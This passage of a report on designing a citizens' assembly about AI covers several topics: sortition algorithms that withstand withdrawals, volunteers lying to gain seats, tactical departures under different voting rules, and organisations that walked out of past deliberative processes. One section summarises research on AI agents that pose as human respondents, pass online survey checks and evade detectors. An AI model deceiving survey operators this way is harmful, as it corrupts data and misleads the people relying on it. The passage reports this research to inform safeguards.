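The algorithm plays this game over many rounds. Every volunteer starts with a probability halfway between *α* and *β*. In each round, the organiser adjusts the probabilities to reduce the loss against the opponent's latest pattern. For example, if the worst breach is a shortage of young people, the organiser raises young volunteers' probabilities a little. The algorithm then moves any probability outside the limits *α* and *β* back to the nearest limit, and the opponent works out the most damaging reply to the new probabilities.

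The final answer is the average of the organiser's probabilities over all rounds. Gambhir and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of this average approaches the lowest possible as the number of rounds grows. Their bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The algorithm can calculate the opponent's move without checking every possible set of withdrawals, of which a pool of 250 people has about 10^75. The loss depends only on the worst breach, which must be a shortage or a surplus in some group. The algorithm can therefore consider each group's shortage and surplus separately, deciding person by person whether a withdrawal would make that breach worse. With 17 groups, this takes 34 passes through the pool. Repeating the search inside a standard optimisation method gives the opponent's best pattern of withdrawals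 in a time that, at least in theory, grows manageably with the size of the pool.

A final step turns the fractional probabilities into a panel. The software takes two volunteers at a time and shifts probability from one to the other until at least one of them reaches 0 or 1. Suppose one has a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.6. There is a one-in-three chance that they become 0.9 and 0; otherwise they become 0 and 0.9. Their averages are still 0.3 and 0.6, and their total is always 0.9. The software repeats this until everyone is either on the panel, at 1, or off it, at 0.

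This preserves each person's chance of selection and the size of the panel, but it does not check the other quotas. The panel may therefore break a quota before anyone has withdrawn, which cannot happen with the leximin and maximum-entropy lotteries.

Gambhir and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from this rounding step, but the limit is loose for panels of ordinary size. For the invented pool with 80 volunteers without a degree and the withdrawal rates used earlier, the theorem guarantees with 97% probability that rounding changes the average number who remain from this group by less than ten. The group's quota is only 24, so a change close to ten would be serious, although typical changes should be much smaller.

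### Tests on six Australian assemblies

Gambhir and colleagues tested the method on data from six Australian assemblies, with pools of 125 to 518 volunteers and target sizes of 41 to 52. Organisers had written quotas for four of the assemblies. For the other two, the researchers set each quota at the number of original panel members in that category, plus or minus two.

They forecast withdrawals from records of other assemblies in the set, using only age and gender, the only traits all six assemblies had recorded. Their formula multiplies the chances of staying rather than the chances of leaving, which suits withdrawal better. The average forecast ranged from 12% to 21%.

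The researchers calculated the most damaging withdrawal probabilities within a chosen radius of the forecast and simulated withdrawals from those, rather than replaying the actual withdrawals. For comparison, they adapted the algorithm of Assos and colleagues to select a whole panel and minimise the same kind of loss.

The table shows the average number of people left after withdrawals when both the method and the opponent used an error radius of 0.15. The withdrawal probabilities for each method were the ones that were worst for its own panel.

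| Assembly | Volunteers | Categories with quotas | Target size | Gambhir and colleagues | Adapted earlier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 17 | 51 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 125 | 12 | 52 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 22 | 41 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 290 | 12 | 50 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 518 | 11 | 47 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 427 | 28 | 49 | 62.8 | 67.8 |

The new method came closer to the target than the earlier algorithm in five of the six assemblies. The exception was the first, where the new method finished four or five people short and the earlier algorithm was almost exact. On average, the new method missed the target by 3.8 people and the earlier algorithm by 6.6.

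Both methods left the sixth panel far too large. Panel size is one quota among many, and a surplus of 14 people on a target of 49 is a breach of 28%. In a group with an upper limit of two, one missing person is a breach of 50%. An algorithm that minimises only the largest percentage breach will therefore allow many extra members to avoid losing one person from a tiny group. This probably explains the sixth panel's size, since that assembly had the most categories. An organiser with a fixed budget would need to cap the size separately, which the method allows for the initial panel.

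The results for panel balance were less favourable. As the opponent grew stronger, the new method's fractional solution eventually had a lower loss than the earlier algorithm. But rounding to whole people raised the loss, especially where quotas were small or tight. For moderate forecasting errors, the tests give organisers no strong reason to expect the new method to produce a better-balanced panel.

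### The price of more equal chances

The panel sizes in the table come from runs with no real limits on selection probabilities, since *α* was 0 and *β* was 1. In separate tests, Gambhir and colleagues started with nearly equal probabilities for everyone and gradually widened the permitted range. In the invented pool of 240 volunteers, the same procedure would start at about 19% for everyone and, halfway through, allow probabilities from about 10% to 60%.

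Widening the range from nearly equal chances to no limits reduced the loss by between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the assembly. For a group with an upper limit of ten, that would bring the group three to eight people closer to its quota. The loss fell roughly in a straight line, slightly faster at first, so a moderate range would give a little more than half of the benefit.

Withdrawals account for only part of this trade-off. In the invented pool, an equal lottery would give the panel about 11 too few people without a degree, a breach of 0.44 before anyone withdraws. The tests do not separate what organisers must give up anyway to correct a skewed pool from what they must also give up to prepare for withdrawals.

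### How strong an opponent to prepare for

Organisers have to choose *γ* without knowing how wrong their forecast is. The researchers used six radii, from 0 to 0.75, to limit both the errors the method prepared for and the errors the opponent could cause, and tested every combination. As expected, the loss was lowest when the two radii matched. When they differed, overestimating the opponent usually raised the loss more than underestimating it.

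One likely reason is that protecting against large errors requires many extra people from groups that might shrink. If those groups do not shrink, the panel has a surplus, which the loss counts the same way as a shortage. Organisers may reasonably consider a shortage worse, because a missing group cannot speak for itself, while a group with two extra members has only somewhat too much influence. An organiser who cares more about shortages could justify a larger radius than these tests suggest.

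For a first assembly on AI, with rates borrowed from assemblies on other subjects, a radius of 0.1 or 0.15 seems a sensible starting point. The organisers can also run the software with a radius of zero to see which groups' selection probabilities change most. A better forecast would be most valuable for those groups.

### What the method does not protect against

The theory allows withdrawals to be linked in any way, but the experiments treated them as independent. Calculating the opponent's best reply exactly is fast in theory but proved impractical to implement, so Gambhir and colleagues used a simpler procedure that changes only individual withdrawal probabilities.

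The simpler version also scores panels differently, by comparing each group's average size after withdrawals with its quota. Links between members do not affect an average, so this score cannot detect them. For example, if a panel of 50 has a target of 40, and everybody stays half the time but 20 people leave the other half, the average is 40. The score then shows no breach of the size quota, even though the panel always misses it by ten. The tests are therefore evidence about wrong probabilities but not about members leaving together.

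The rule on the expected number of withdrawals also restricts the opponent. If the forecast gives everyone a 20% chance of leaving, the opponent may choose the pattern described earlier, with a 56% chance in one case out of ten and 16% in the others, because it averages 20%. But if the organisers based their forecast on undisturbed assemblies and put everyone at 16%, the same pattern would raise the expected total by a quarter. The rules forbid that however large *γ* is, so the model does not cover a boycott that raises the expected total above the forecast.

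The fixed total applies to the pool rather than the panel, so the opponent can still increase losses among members. It can lower the withdrawal probabilities of volunteers who are unlikely to be selected and raise the probabilities of those who are likely to be selected. On a panel of 40, with *γ* at 0.15, this could add as many as six expected withdrawals. To prepare for a general rise in withdrawals, organisers would have to increase the forecast and run the method again.

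The loss also counts only traits with quotas. If a press campaign drives away members who are worried about AI, the method gives no protection unless there is a quota on prior views about AI. Even with that quota, the organisers would need to forecast withdrawals for each category of view.

### Extra members or alternates

A panel built to withstand withdrawals and a panel with alternates can involve the same people. The invented panel is forecast to lose a quarter of its members without a degree and a tenth of its graduates. To finish with about 24 members without a degree and 16 graduates, the organisers could seat 32 and 18 from the start, or seat 24 and 16 and keep the other ten people as alternates.

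The table compares the chances of meeting both education quotas if the forecast is right, people leave independently and alternates withdraw at the same rates as members.

| Plan | Exact quotas | Quotas allowing two more or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 members from the start | 5% | 67% |
| 40 members and 10 alternates | 44% | 82% |

Both plans produce the same shortages, because the same 50 people are available and the same ones leave. The plan with alternates does better only because the organisers can send home anyone they do not need, which prevents surpluses. The advantage is large when quotas are exact and smaller when they allow leeway.

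Linked withdrawals reduce the difference further. If 56% of these 50 people withdraw because of a leaked list, 22 remain under either plan. Alternates help organisers make good use of the people available, but they cannot make up for a shortage of people.

Alternates are the better choice when most withdrawals happen on or before the opening day. The organisers can then see who is missing and keep to a fixed budget and number of seats. These conditions fit most short assemblies, including one on AI that meets over two weekends.

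Extra members are preferable when organisers expect people to leave during the deliberation. An extra member will have heard all the evidence, which an alternate who went home after the first morning will have missed. Using extra members also spares organisers from choosing which alternates to seat after seeing who has left. That choice gives organisers some influence over the panel, which the losing side in a dispute over AI could accuse them of abusing. However, the budget for a panel that starts with 50 members must cover the possibility that nearly all of them stay.

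Organisers can combine the two plans by seating a few extra people from groups likely to shrink later and keeping alternates for the opening day. Assos and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that selects members and alternates together. The number of simulated outcomes it needs grows with the combined number of members and alternates, so with 40 members and eight alternates it needs roughly six times as many as when selecting alternates alone. The researchers also warn that choosing members for their reliability gives up the fairness guarantees of the usual lotteries.

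A long-running panel can also wait to see who leaves, as the organisers of the British energy panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* did. A short assembly on AI would need to prepare for withdrawals before it starts. Its organisers could ask volunteers who were not drawn whether they would remain available, and reserve a later date for the opening session in case a disruption removes more people than the alternates can replace.

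## When people join or leave in order to change the result

The methods described so far assume that volunteers answer truthfully and that members withdraw by chance. Someone who cares strongly about the pace of AI development could violate either assumption, by lying on the registration form to improve their odds of a seat or by leaving when an empty seat would change the outcome. Researchers have studied the lying in detail, but their theorems don't cover what happens after the draw, so working out what a member could gain by leaving requires looking at the voting rules.

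### Three ways to profit from a false answer

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a climate panel of ten. To match the population, the panel needs two people who are less concerned about climate change and eight who are more concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being selected. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance.

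The researchers define three measures of manipulation, and this single lie has an effect on each:

- *Internal manipulability* is the most that a group of liars can raise the chance of one of its own members. Here the liar gains 32 percentage points.
- *External manipulability* is the most that the liars can lower someone else's chance. The four volunteers who really are less concerned drop from 50% to 40%.
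- *Composition manipulability* is the largest number of seats, on average, that the liars can shift to a group. Concerned people gain 0.4 of a seat, because the liar has a 40% chance of taking one that belongs to the other side.

For each measure, the researchers consider the worst case. They assume the liars know the selection algorithm and every volunteer's traits, coordinate perfectly and risk no penalty. When the pool is skewed, no selection method can remove the incentive to lie, because the quotas require better odds for people from scarce groups. But how much liars can gain depends on the method.

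### Why leximin is easy to exploit

Under leximin, which raises the lowest selection probabilities first, a volunteer with no chance of a seat can sometimes guarantee one with a single lie, however many people volunteer. Suppose the quotas require half the panel to have a degree and half to be worried about AI. The pool has many unworried graduates, some worried graduates and some unworried non-graduates, but no worried non-graduates. No unworried graduate can have a seat, because the panel would need a worried non-graduate for each one to meet both quotas.

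Now one of the unworried graduates claims to be worried and to have no degree. A panel that includes the liar then has room for one honest unworried graduate. The honest unworried graduates all share that single seat, so their chances are the lowest in the pool, and leximin raises those chances as far as possible by putting the liar on every panel. Extra volunteers do not solve the problem, because new unworried graduates can also be selected only alongside the liar.

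Flanigan and colleagues also prove that a coalition smaller than half the panel can capture one seat for each of its members. They prove their results for a version of leximin that allows small departures from the quotas, but they expect the usual version to behave similarly.

They then tested several rules on eight real pools, copying each pool until it had at least 100 volunteers per seat. One simulated liar claimed the most under-represented answer to every question. This lie requires only a rough idea of who tends not to volunteer, but it still worked under leximin in the enlarged pools. Under a rule that minimises the highest chance of selection, lying helped much less as the pools grew. However, this rule gave at least one volunteer in every original pool no chance of selection.

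### What Goldilocks and maximum entropy guarantee

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which avoids both very low and very high chances. If everyone's chance would be *e* in an equal lottery, the rule minimises

highest chance / *e* + *e* / lowest chance.

In the invented pool of 240 people used earlier, *e* is one in six. The table shows what a graduate under 45 could gain there by claiming to have no degree.

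| Selection rule | Chance if honest | Chance after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 10% | 67% |
| Goldilocks | 14% | 55% |
| Maximum entropy | 17% | 48% |

The lie raises the person's chance of selection most under leximin, but it still almost quadruples that chance under Goldilocks and nearly triples it under maximum entropy, because the pool has so few young people without degrees.

The theorem for Goldilocks shows that if *c* people lie in a pool of *n*, and the rarest combination of traits has *m* people, a liar's maximum gain is proportional to the larger of √*c*/*n* and 1/(*m* − *c*). Under leximin, the gain can be proportional to *c*/*n* instead of √*c*/*n*. So if liars always make up 5% of the pool, recruiting more volunteers reduces their maximum gain under Goldilocks but may not under leximin.

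This guarantee holds only if every honest volunteer fits on at least one valid panel and each combination of traits in the pool is shared by more people than the panel has seats. A panel of 40 would need a pool with at least 41 people for each combination, which few organisers will have. The invented pool has only 20 young people without degrees, and the Swiss assembly on AI averaged far fewer volunteers per combination.

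Goldilocks still did well on nine real pools. In seven of them, the lowest and highest chances of a seat it gave any volunteer were both within 10% of the best any rule could achieve. But in four of the nine, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat whichever rule the organisers used.

De Azevedo and Gölz study maximum-entropy selection, which makes every valid panel equally likely. They prove that the gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the best possible rate. Their assumption is less demanding because only some combinations of traits must be common, as long as people with those combinations could fill a valid panel by themselves. There must also be too few liars to make those combinations scarce.

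However, the proof is of little use at realistic sizes. It limits anyone's chance to at most *k*/(*κ*^*k* × *n*), where *k* is the number of seats, *n* is the number of volunteers, and *κ* is roughly the share of the pool that each common combination must have. Even if only two combinations are needed and each makes up half the pool, a panel of 40 would need about 44 trillion volunteers before this limit fell below 100%.

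The true chances are usually much lower than the limit, but someone in the pool often has a very high one. De Azevedo and Gölz compared four rules, including leximin, Goldilocks and maximum entropy, on 47 real pools and recorded the highest chance each rule gave anyone. In the median pool, that chance was 100% under all four rules. If one volunteer is certain of a seat because nobody else has a required trait, an impostor who claims the trait has about an even chance of taking the seat. Changing the selection rule cannot prevent that, but finding more volunteers with the trait would help.

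Maximum entropy also makes the draw as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so a company or campaign group cannot easily tell beforehand which volunteers would be worth bribing. This protection ends when the organisers tell people they have a seat.

### What volunteers are known to do

The theorems allow for large, well-informed conspiracies, but in the practitioners' accounts that Baharav and Flanigan collected, people who misreport seem to act alone. The researchers warn that this could change if assemblies gain political influence. People who misreport usually want to improve their own chances or take seats from another group. They tend to claim membership of more marginalised groups, especially when organisers would find the claim hard to check or awkward to challenge. These accounts are anecdotes without counts, so they show that lying happens but not how often.

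Random invitations make a conspiracy difficult. If organisers send 12,000 letters in a country of 60 million, each person has a one in 5,000 chance of receiving one, so a campaign group with 10,000 members would receive about two. Even if both recipients volunteered and lied, they would be only two of 240 people in the pool. A movement with a million supporters would receive about 200 letters and could publicly tell its supporters how to answer. The protection is therefore weaker against broad movements than against a single company. The protection disappears if anyone can volunteer through a website.

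Flanigan and colleagues suggest that organisers could reduce the temptation to lie by recruiting more volunteers or by dropping quotas on traits that strongly affect who volunteers. A person's opinion about AI is probably such a trait, and nobody can verify it. But dropping a quota on it would remove the only direct protection against a pool in which one opinion is over-represented.

In the earlier example, 144 of the 240 volunteers want faster AI development. Without a quota on views, they would get 24 of the 40 seats, but they would get only 16 if the seats matched the public's views. If a quota reserves the other 24 seats for the 96 volunteers who do not want faster development, a supporter can raise their chance of a seat from 11% to 25% by lying about their views.

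Suppose 20 supporters lie about their views. On average they take about four of the 24 seats meant for other people, which gives their side 20 seats in all. That is four too many, but fewer than the 24 their side would hold without the quota. The quota would lose all its benefit only if 48 of the 144 supporters lied. Practitioners describe scattered individuals rather than organised groups, so one broad quota on views still seems worth having.

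### How the counting rule rewards leaving

The selection theorems do not cover what happens after members take their seats. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* models an opponent who causes the withdrawals that most damage the quotas, but a real member is more likely to care about the vote. Three departures can be enough to pass a motion even if the assembly still meets every quota.

A panel of 40 might have 30 members in favour of a motion and ten against, with 80% support needed for a recommendation. If everyone stays, the motion gets 75% and fails. If three opponents leave and only the people present count, it gets 30 votes out of 37, or 81%, and passes. In general, a motion with *f* supporters passes at a threshold *t* if at most *f*(1 − *t*)/*t* opponents are present. Here that limit is 7.5, so the motion passes once seven or fewer opponents remain.

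The outcome depends on whom the rule counts:

| Rule | Everyone stays | Three opponents leave | Ten opponents and one supporter leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of those present | Fails, 30 of 40 | Passes, 30 of 37 | Passes, 29 of 29 |
| 80% of the original 40, or 32 votes | Fails, 30 votes | Fails, 30 votes | Fails, 29 votes |
| 80% of those present, with a quorum of 30 | Fails, 30 of 40 | Passes, 30 of 37 | No vote, 29 present |

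When only those present count, opponents who leave help the supporters. Supporters could therefore gain by making the meetings so unpleasant that a few opponents give up. Organisers who use this rule need to watch how the majority treats the minority, as well as looking out for protests.

A threshold based on the original panel removes that reward but makes every absence count as a vote against. Opponents can go home early without weakening their side, but a supporter's absence can defeat the motion. A motion with 33 supporters out of 40 would pass if everyone voted. If two of them were ill, it would get 31 votes and fail, even though 82% of the people in the room supported it.

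A *quorum*, the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid vote, gives a losing minority a reason to leave. Suppose a panel of 40 decides by simple majority, has a quorum of 30, and is split 28 to 12. The 12 will lose if they stay, but they can block the vote by leaving, because the panel lacks a quorum whenever 11 or more members are absent.

If the ten opponents in the example walked out together, exactly 30 members would remain and the motion would pass unanimously. But if one supporter were already absent, the same walkout would leave 29 members and stop the vote.

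These calculations show what members could gain, but not how often they act on such incentives. To do so, members need to know roughly how the others will vote, which is easy after a show of hands on a draft recommendation and much harder before the panel has discussed one.

### Leaving to bring in an ally or discredit the panel

A member might also leave so that an alternate with the same opinion can take the seat. This adds no votes, so it makes sense only if the alternate is more persuasive, or if the member has developed doubts and a campaign group wants someone firmer. An outsider would gain more by pressing an opponent to resign when the next alternate is an ally. On a panel split 20 to 20, that would produce a majority of 21 to 19.

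Both plans depend on knowing who the next replacement will be. Someone could learn this from a public, numbered list of alternates, or from a replacement method that always picks the same person for a given vacancy.

A member who lied to get a seat is a special case. If someone who wants faster AI development claimed to oppose it, the organisers will probably replace them with a genuine opponent, so the liar's side will lose the seat it gained.

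No voting rule can stop a member from leaving in order to discredit the panel. Someone who expects to lose can resign publicly and tell journalists that the experts were one-sided. The complaint may be justified, so the organisers cannot treat every critical resignation as a tactic. They can respond more easily if they have kept recordings of the expert sessions and a record of any complaints the member made before resigning.

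### Why the pool for an AI assembly changes over time

Volunteers' circumstances and opinions can change without any dishonesty. A software tester who registers in January may take a job at an AI company in March. A translator may lose most of their work to AI between the draw and the first session. Both people's registration forms would then be out of date, and alternates' forms go out of date in the same way.

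A person who takes a job at an AI company after registering may have a conflict of interest, so organisers should ask about employment again when they offer a seat and on the opening day.

Changes of opinion call for more care, because the public may have changed its mind as well. Suppose 40% of the public and 16 of the 40 members want faster AI development. A serious accident then changes the minds of a quarter of these supporters, both on the panel and outside it. Support falls to 30% in both groups, which leaves 12 supporters on the panel. If organisers used replacements to bring the number back to 16, they would make the panel less representative.

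If a campaign has targeted only the members, the panel would still have 12 supporters, but support among the public would be 40%, so the panel would have four too few to be representative. The members' answers look the same in both cases, so organisers can tell them apart only by asking a new sample of the public the same question.

### Automated and duplicate volunteers

Some volunteers may also not be real people, and one person may register several times. Posting letters to named individuals makes both difficult, especially if each letter contains a single-use code. The risk is greater if organisers recruit through an open website or a commercial survey panel.

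There is strong evidence that AI systems can complete online surveys convincingly. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that evaded extensive checks and gave answers coherent enough to pass as human. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) generated AI answers to three real surveys and compared them with human ones. Existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance when an AI agent adopted a persona and used it to complete the whole survey.

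The agents' behaviour across a whole survey still left clues. Wang and colleagues combined several of them and scored 0.14 higher than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that targeted instructions to an agent can hide individual clues.

How often people use such agents is less clear. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found text probably not written by a person in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and created the detection tool, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The true figures could be higher if some agents evade detection.

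Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse several different risks. One of these critics works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. A report from another survey company, CloudResearch, is more worrying. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson writes that the company has detected fully autonomous agents attempting its surveys, after earlier monitoring had found none. If CloudResearch identified them correctly, there is at least some real use of such agents, but the report gives no rate for an assembly to plan around.

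Careless or dishonest people can easily look like bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes criticism of a study that used unfiltered data from Amazon Mechanical Turk and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. Some AI agents are easy to identify. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that operated a web browser often admitted to being AI and refused to complete surveys meant for people.

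All this evidence concerns surveys, where false respondents can collect many small payments. Someone who wanted to disrupt an assembly would need far fewer false volunteers. Suppose ten enter the invented pool as young people without degrees, raising that group from 20 to 30. Leximin still gives the group 14 seats, so each genuine member's chance of selection falls from 70% to 47%. The false volunteers make up 4% of the pool but get nearly five seats on average, or 12% of the panel.

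They cannot take those seats in person unless somebody comes and poses as them. More likely, nearly five members from a scarce group would not turn up. Organisers might record them as ordinary withdrawals and conclude that young people without degrees are unreliable.

### Safeguards and their costs

Identity checks are the most direct protection against duplicate and automated volunteers. Their main drawback is that they may discourage people who lack documents or distrust officials, some of whom probably belong to the groups that already withdraw most. Checking only the 40 members and eight alternates takes a fifth of the work of checking all 240 volunteers, but false entries would already have distorted the draw. A sensible compromise is to telephone everyone in the scarcest groups before the draw, since false entries do the most damage there. In the example with ten false volunteers, this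 would take 30 calls.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends asking respondents about AI use, adding open-ended attention checks and tracking keystrokes. The questions are easy to add, but keystroke tracking is intrusive and could wrongly flag people who dictate their answers or paste them from a translation program. A volunteer who uses AI to help with the form may also still be genuine. A short conversation is better evidence that a real person intends to come.

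Documents are less useful for checking employment and education. A payslip can confirm that someone works for an AI company, but no document proves that a person has no connection with one. Similarly, a certificate proves that someone has a degree, but a graduate who claims not to have one can withhold the certificate. Organisers could search public professional profiles, but this would intrude somewhat on privacy and would reveal least about people without one.

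A signed declaration of interests takes a few minutes to complete and covers interests that a payslip doesn't show, such as shares, consultancy and membership of campaign groups. It relies on honesty, but it gives organisers clear grounds to remove someone who has concealed a serious conflict. It might also have revealed, before the first meeting, the campaign-group membership that apparently led to an Irish member losing their seat.

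It is hard to decide which interests should disqualify someone. About a third of the Swiss respondents expected AI to replace or transform their job within five years, and a panel that excluded everyone with that much at stake would no longer resemble the public. Organisers could exclude people who currently work for AI companies or have substantial investments in them, and ask everyone else only to disclose their interests to the organisers. They should publish the rule before the draw so that nobody can accuse them of writing it to remove a particular person.

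Keeping the membership list secret protects members from lobbying, harassment and pressure from employers. It also prevents journalists and campaigners from finding conflicts of interest that the organisers have missed, and the public has to trust that the members exist and match the quotas. Organisers can reduce these problems by publishing anonymous totals for each trait and letting an independent auditor compare the list with the registration forms. They can also release names after the final vote if members agree. Names could still easily get out before then, because 40 members have families and colleagues, and one photograph of a session could identify many of them.

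Drawing lots among suitable alternates makes it harder to arrange for a particular replacement. If four alternates would restore the quotas equally well and one is an ally of the person planning the departure, the plan has a one in four chance of succeeding. The draw does not affect the panel's balance when the alternates have the same recorded traits, but an assembly that records many traits may have to accept a slightly less balanced panel to keep the choice unpredictable.

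Publishing members' reasons for leaving would help outsiders see whether one side is losing more people than the other. But a member who left for tactical reasons can claim to be ill, and an honest member may not want the public to know about an illness or a family problem. On a panel of 40, even an entry such as "one withdrawal, health" could identify someone whose absence the others noticed. The organisers can publish broad categories, such as practical reasons, objections to the process and no reason given, and let members add a public statement. Someone who wants to discredit the panel could use the statement to do so, but they could speak to the press anyway.

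## Where AI developers and affected groups should sit

When a resident leaves a citizens' assembly, the organisers can usually find another with similar traits, but they may be unable to replace an AI company or campaign group that stops cooperating. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and each has information about its own systems that nobody else can supply. A company can therefore demand changes to the process as a condition of taking part.

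If organisers chose one of five frontier developers by lottery, its representative could not speak for the other four, which are its competitors. Company representatives also act on instructions, so they may have to keep defending a position after a good argument has changed their minds.

Frontier AI developers employ too few people for a quota. If 60,000 of a country's 60 million residents (0.1%) worked for them, a random panel of 40 would include one of these employees about 4% of the time.

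Affected groups are people whose work, rights or safety depend on the policy more than most people's do. They can be almost as hard to seat as AI developers. If translators make up 0.5% of the population, a random panel of 40 has an 18% chance of including one. Organisers could reserve a seat for a translator, but they would also need a second translator in case the first withdrew. If translators volunteered at the same rate as everyone else, a pool of 240 volunteers would include at least two only about one time in three.

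Other affected people are not on any list. Someone who labels training data for a foreign company may live outside the country that holds the assembly. An illustrator may not know that a developer trained a model on their work, and nobody can say who a future accident would harm.

### What happened when organisations left

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, began talks on a voluntary code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Sixteen months later, nine privacy and consumer advocates left the talks together. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they argued that companies should in many situations need a person's permission to use facial recognition on them. Industry participants had not accepted this even when a company that people had never heard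 of wanted to identify them by name on a public street.

The nine who withdrew represented all the major privacy and consumer groups in the talks, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. The NTIA expressed disappointment but said several other participants wanted to continue. One industry participant thought the companies could agree on matters such as transparency and data security by themselves, and EFF replied that nobody would be left to speak for consumers.

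The official record, NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, lists three more meetings. At the last, in June 2016, a group of stakeholders agreed on a best-practices document, although the original goal had been an enforceable code. Consumer Federation of America objected in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the document did not even encourage companies to ask for consent. The document only "encouraged" them to "consider" issues such as the risks to the people whose faces they recorded.

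The advocates had little bargaining power because the companies did not need an agreement. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, argued that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might limit their business. Without a code, they could carry on as before, except in places such as Illinois and Texas, which already required consent. An assembly on frontier AI could have the same imbalance. If it collapses and no policy follows, developers continue at the pace they choose, so threatening to leave gives them more bargaining power than it gives people who want restrictions.

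An organisation may also leave to put its efforts elsewhere. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 from the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with civil society groups. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. Access Now wanted firm limits on some uses of AI and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it recognised that the Partnership's publications would not support these positions. It set no conditions for staying in the letter. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that she hoped the work would show results over the following year.

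The closest case to an assembly on AI is Scotland's Climate Assembly. Extinction Rebellion (XR), a protest movement that had campaigned for the assembly, held two of the 25 seats on the stewarding group that helped shape the process. Its representatives resigned about a week before the first session in November 2020. They explained in Bella Caledonia's *If Citizens Assemblies are the way forward* (2020) that they wanted members to hear a full range of views, including those of economists who question growth, and to be free to look beyond the government's target of net zero emissions by 2045. They objected that the secretariat, staffed by civil servants, had rejected the economist Julia Steinberger as an evidence lead because she had voiced support for XR.

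The government expressed disappointment, The Herald reported, and the assembly went ahead. The Scottish Government's research report, *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, records 106 members and seven weekends of online meetings. Transition Black Isle's *Scotland's Climate Assembly 2020* reports 81 recommendations, which went to the Scottish Parliament in June 2021. The law that created the assembly required ministers to publish a response within six months, according to the Scottish Government's account of the arrangements.

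The two representatives thought their exit had some effect. A month later, they reported in XR Scotland's *Reflecting on interacting with a government-led Climate Citizens Assembly* that the secretariat had at least begun to use the language of their demands. They also thought others on the stewarding group, including members of parliament, had become more active. These are the impressions of people who had just left and wanted to justify it. Their clearest success came before they left. The civil servants had proposed asking members how Scotland should "respond to climate change". XR suggested and helped to organise a workshop on the question, and the assembly eventually considered how Scotland should "change to tackle the climate emergency" effectively and fairly.

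XR's exit in Scotland did less damage than the advocates' exit from the NTIA talks because XR was not writing the recommendations. The NTIA participants wrote the document themselves, so those who stayed could write it without the advocates. In Scotland, the members chosen by lottery still held every seat and every vote after XR left. An assembly on AI should likewise let organisations influence the evidence but not draft or vote on the recommendations.

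All three cases involve campaigners, who had reason to publicise their departure, so they are weaker evidence about companies, which may prefer to leave quietly and speak to ministers in private. The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks compared citizen forums in Australia and Germany in *The Politics of Public Deliberation* (2011) and found that interest groups react to them strategically. Some groups used the forums to promote their case, improve their image or learn how the public responded to their arguments. Others stayed away or tried to discredit the forum, especially when they saw it as a threat to their existing influence. Frontier developers have excellent access to governments, so organisers should not assume that an invitation will be enough to keep them involved.

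### Comparing the possible places

Organisers can keep an organised interest off the panel, admit it, or give it a role alongside the panel. The table shows what one withdrawal would do under each arrangement. A withdrawal means the loss of one member where individuals hold the seats, and of a whole organisation where organisations hold them.

| Arrangement | Representation | Information | Legitimacy |
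|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude people with a direct interest from the draw | Nobody with that interest is on the panel to leave | The panel already relies on outside witnesses | Excluded people may object from the start |
| Admit them at their population share | Another resident can take the seat | Small loss, since company staff must keep secrets | Small loss, unless the press treats the member as a delegate |
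| Hear them as witnesses | Panel unchanged | Severe loss if only that witness has the facts | The absent side can call the panel uninformed |
| Put them on an advisory or oversight group | Panel unchanged, but one interest loses its say over the process | Some loss of advice on evidence and speakers | Serious loss if nobody else speaks for that interest |
| Give affected groups a separate panel | A small group may lose its only member | Loss of first-hand experience | Small for one person, serious if the whole panel leaves |
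| Mix lay members with office-holders | A party or public body can send a substitute | Loss of knowledge about carrying out the policy | The institution may appear to reject the process |

**Excluding or admitting individuals.** Excluding the staff of frontier developers hardly affects how well a panel mirrors the population, because in the example above they would hold an average of 0.04 of the 40 seats. The main benefit is to the panel's reputation. Brett Hennig of the Sortition Foundation, quoted by the XR representatives in Bella Caledonia, argues that random selection breaks the link with vested interests. That claim is harder to believe when a member works for a company whose products the panel is judging.

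But staff do not necessarily share their employer's interests. By the time Landemore and Tang published their essay in September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to back an international slowdown. A rule excluding company staff would also exclude these dissenters, so organisers should invite some of them to give evidence.

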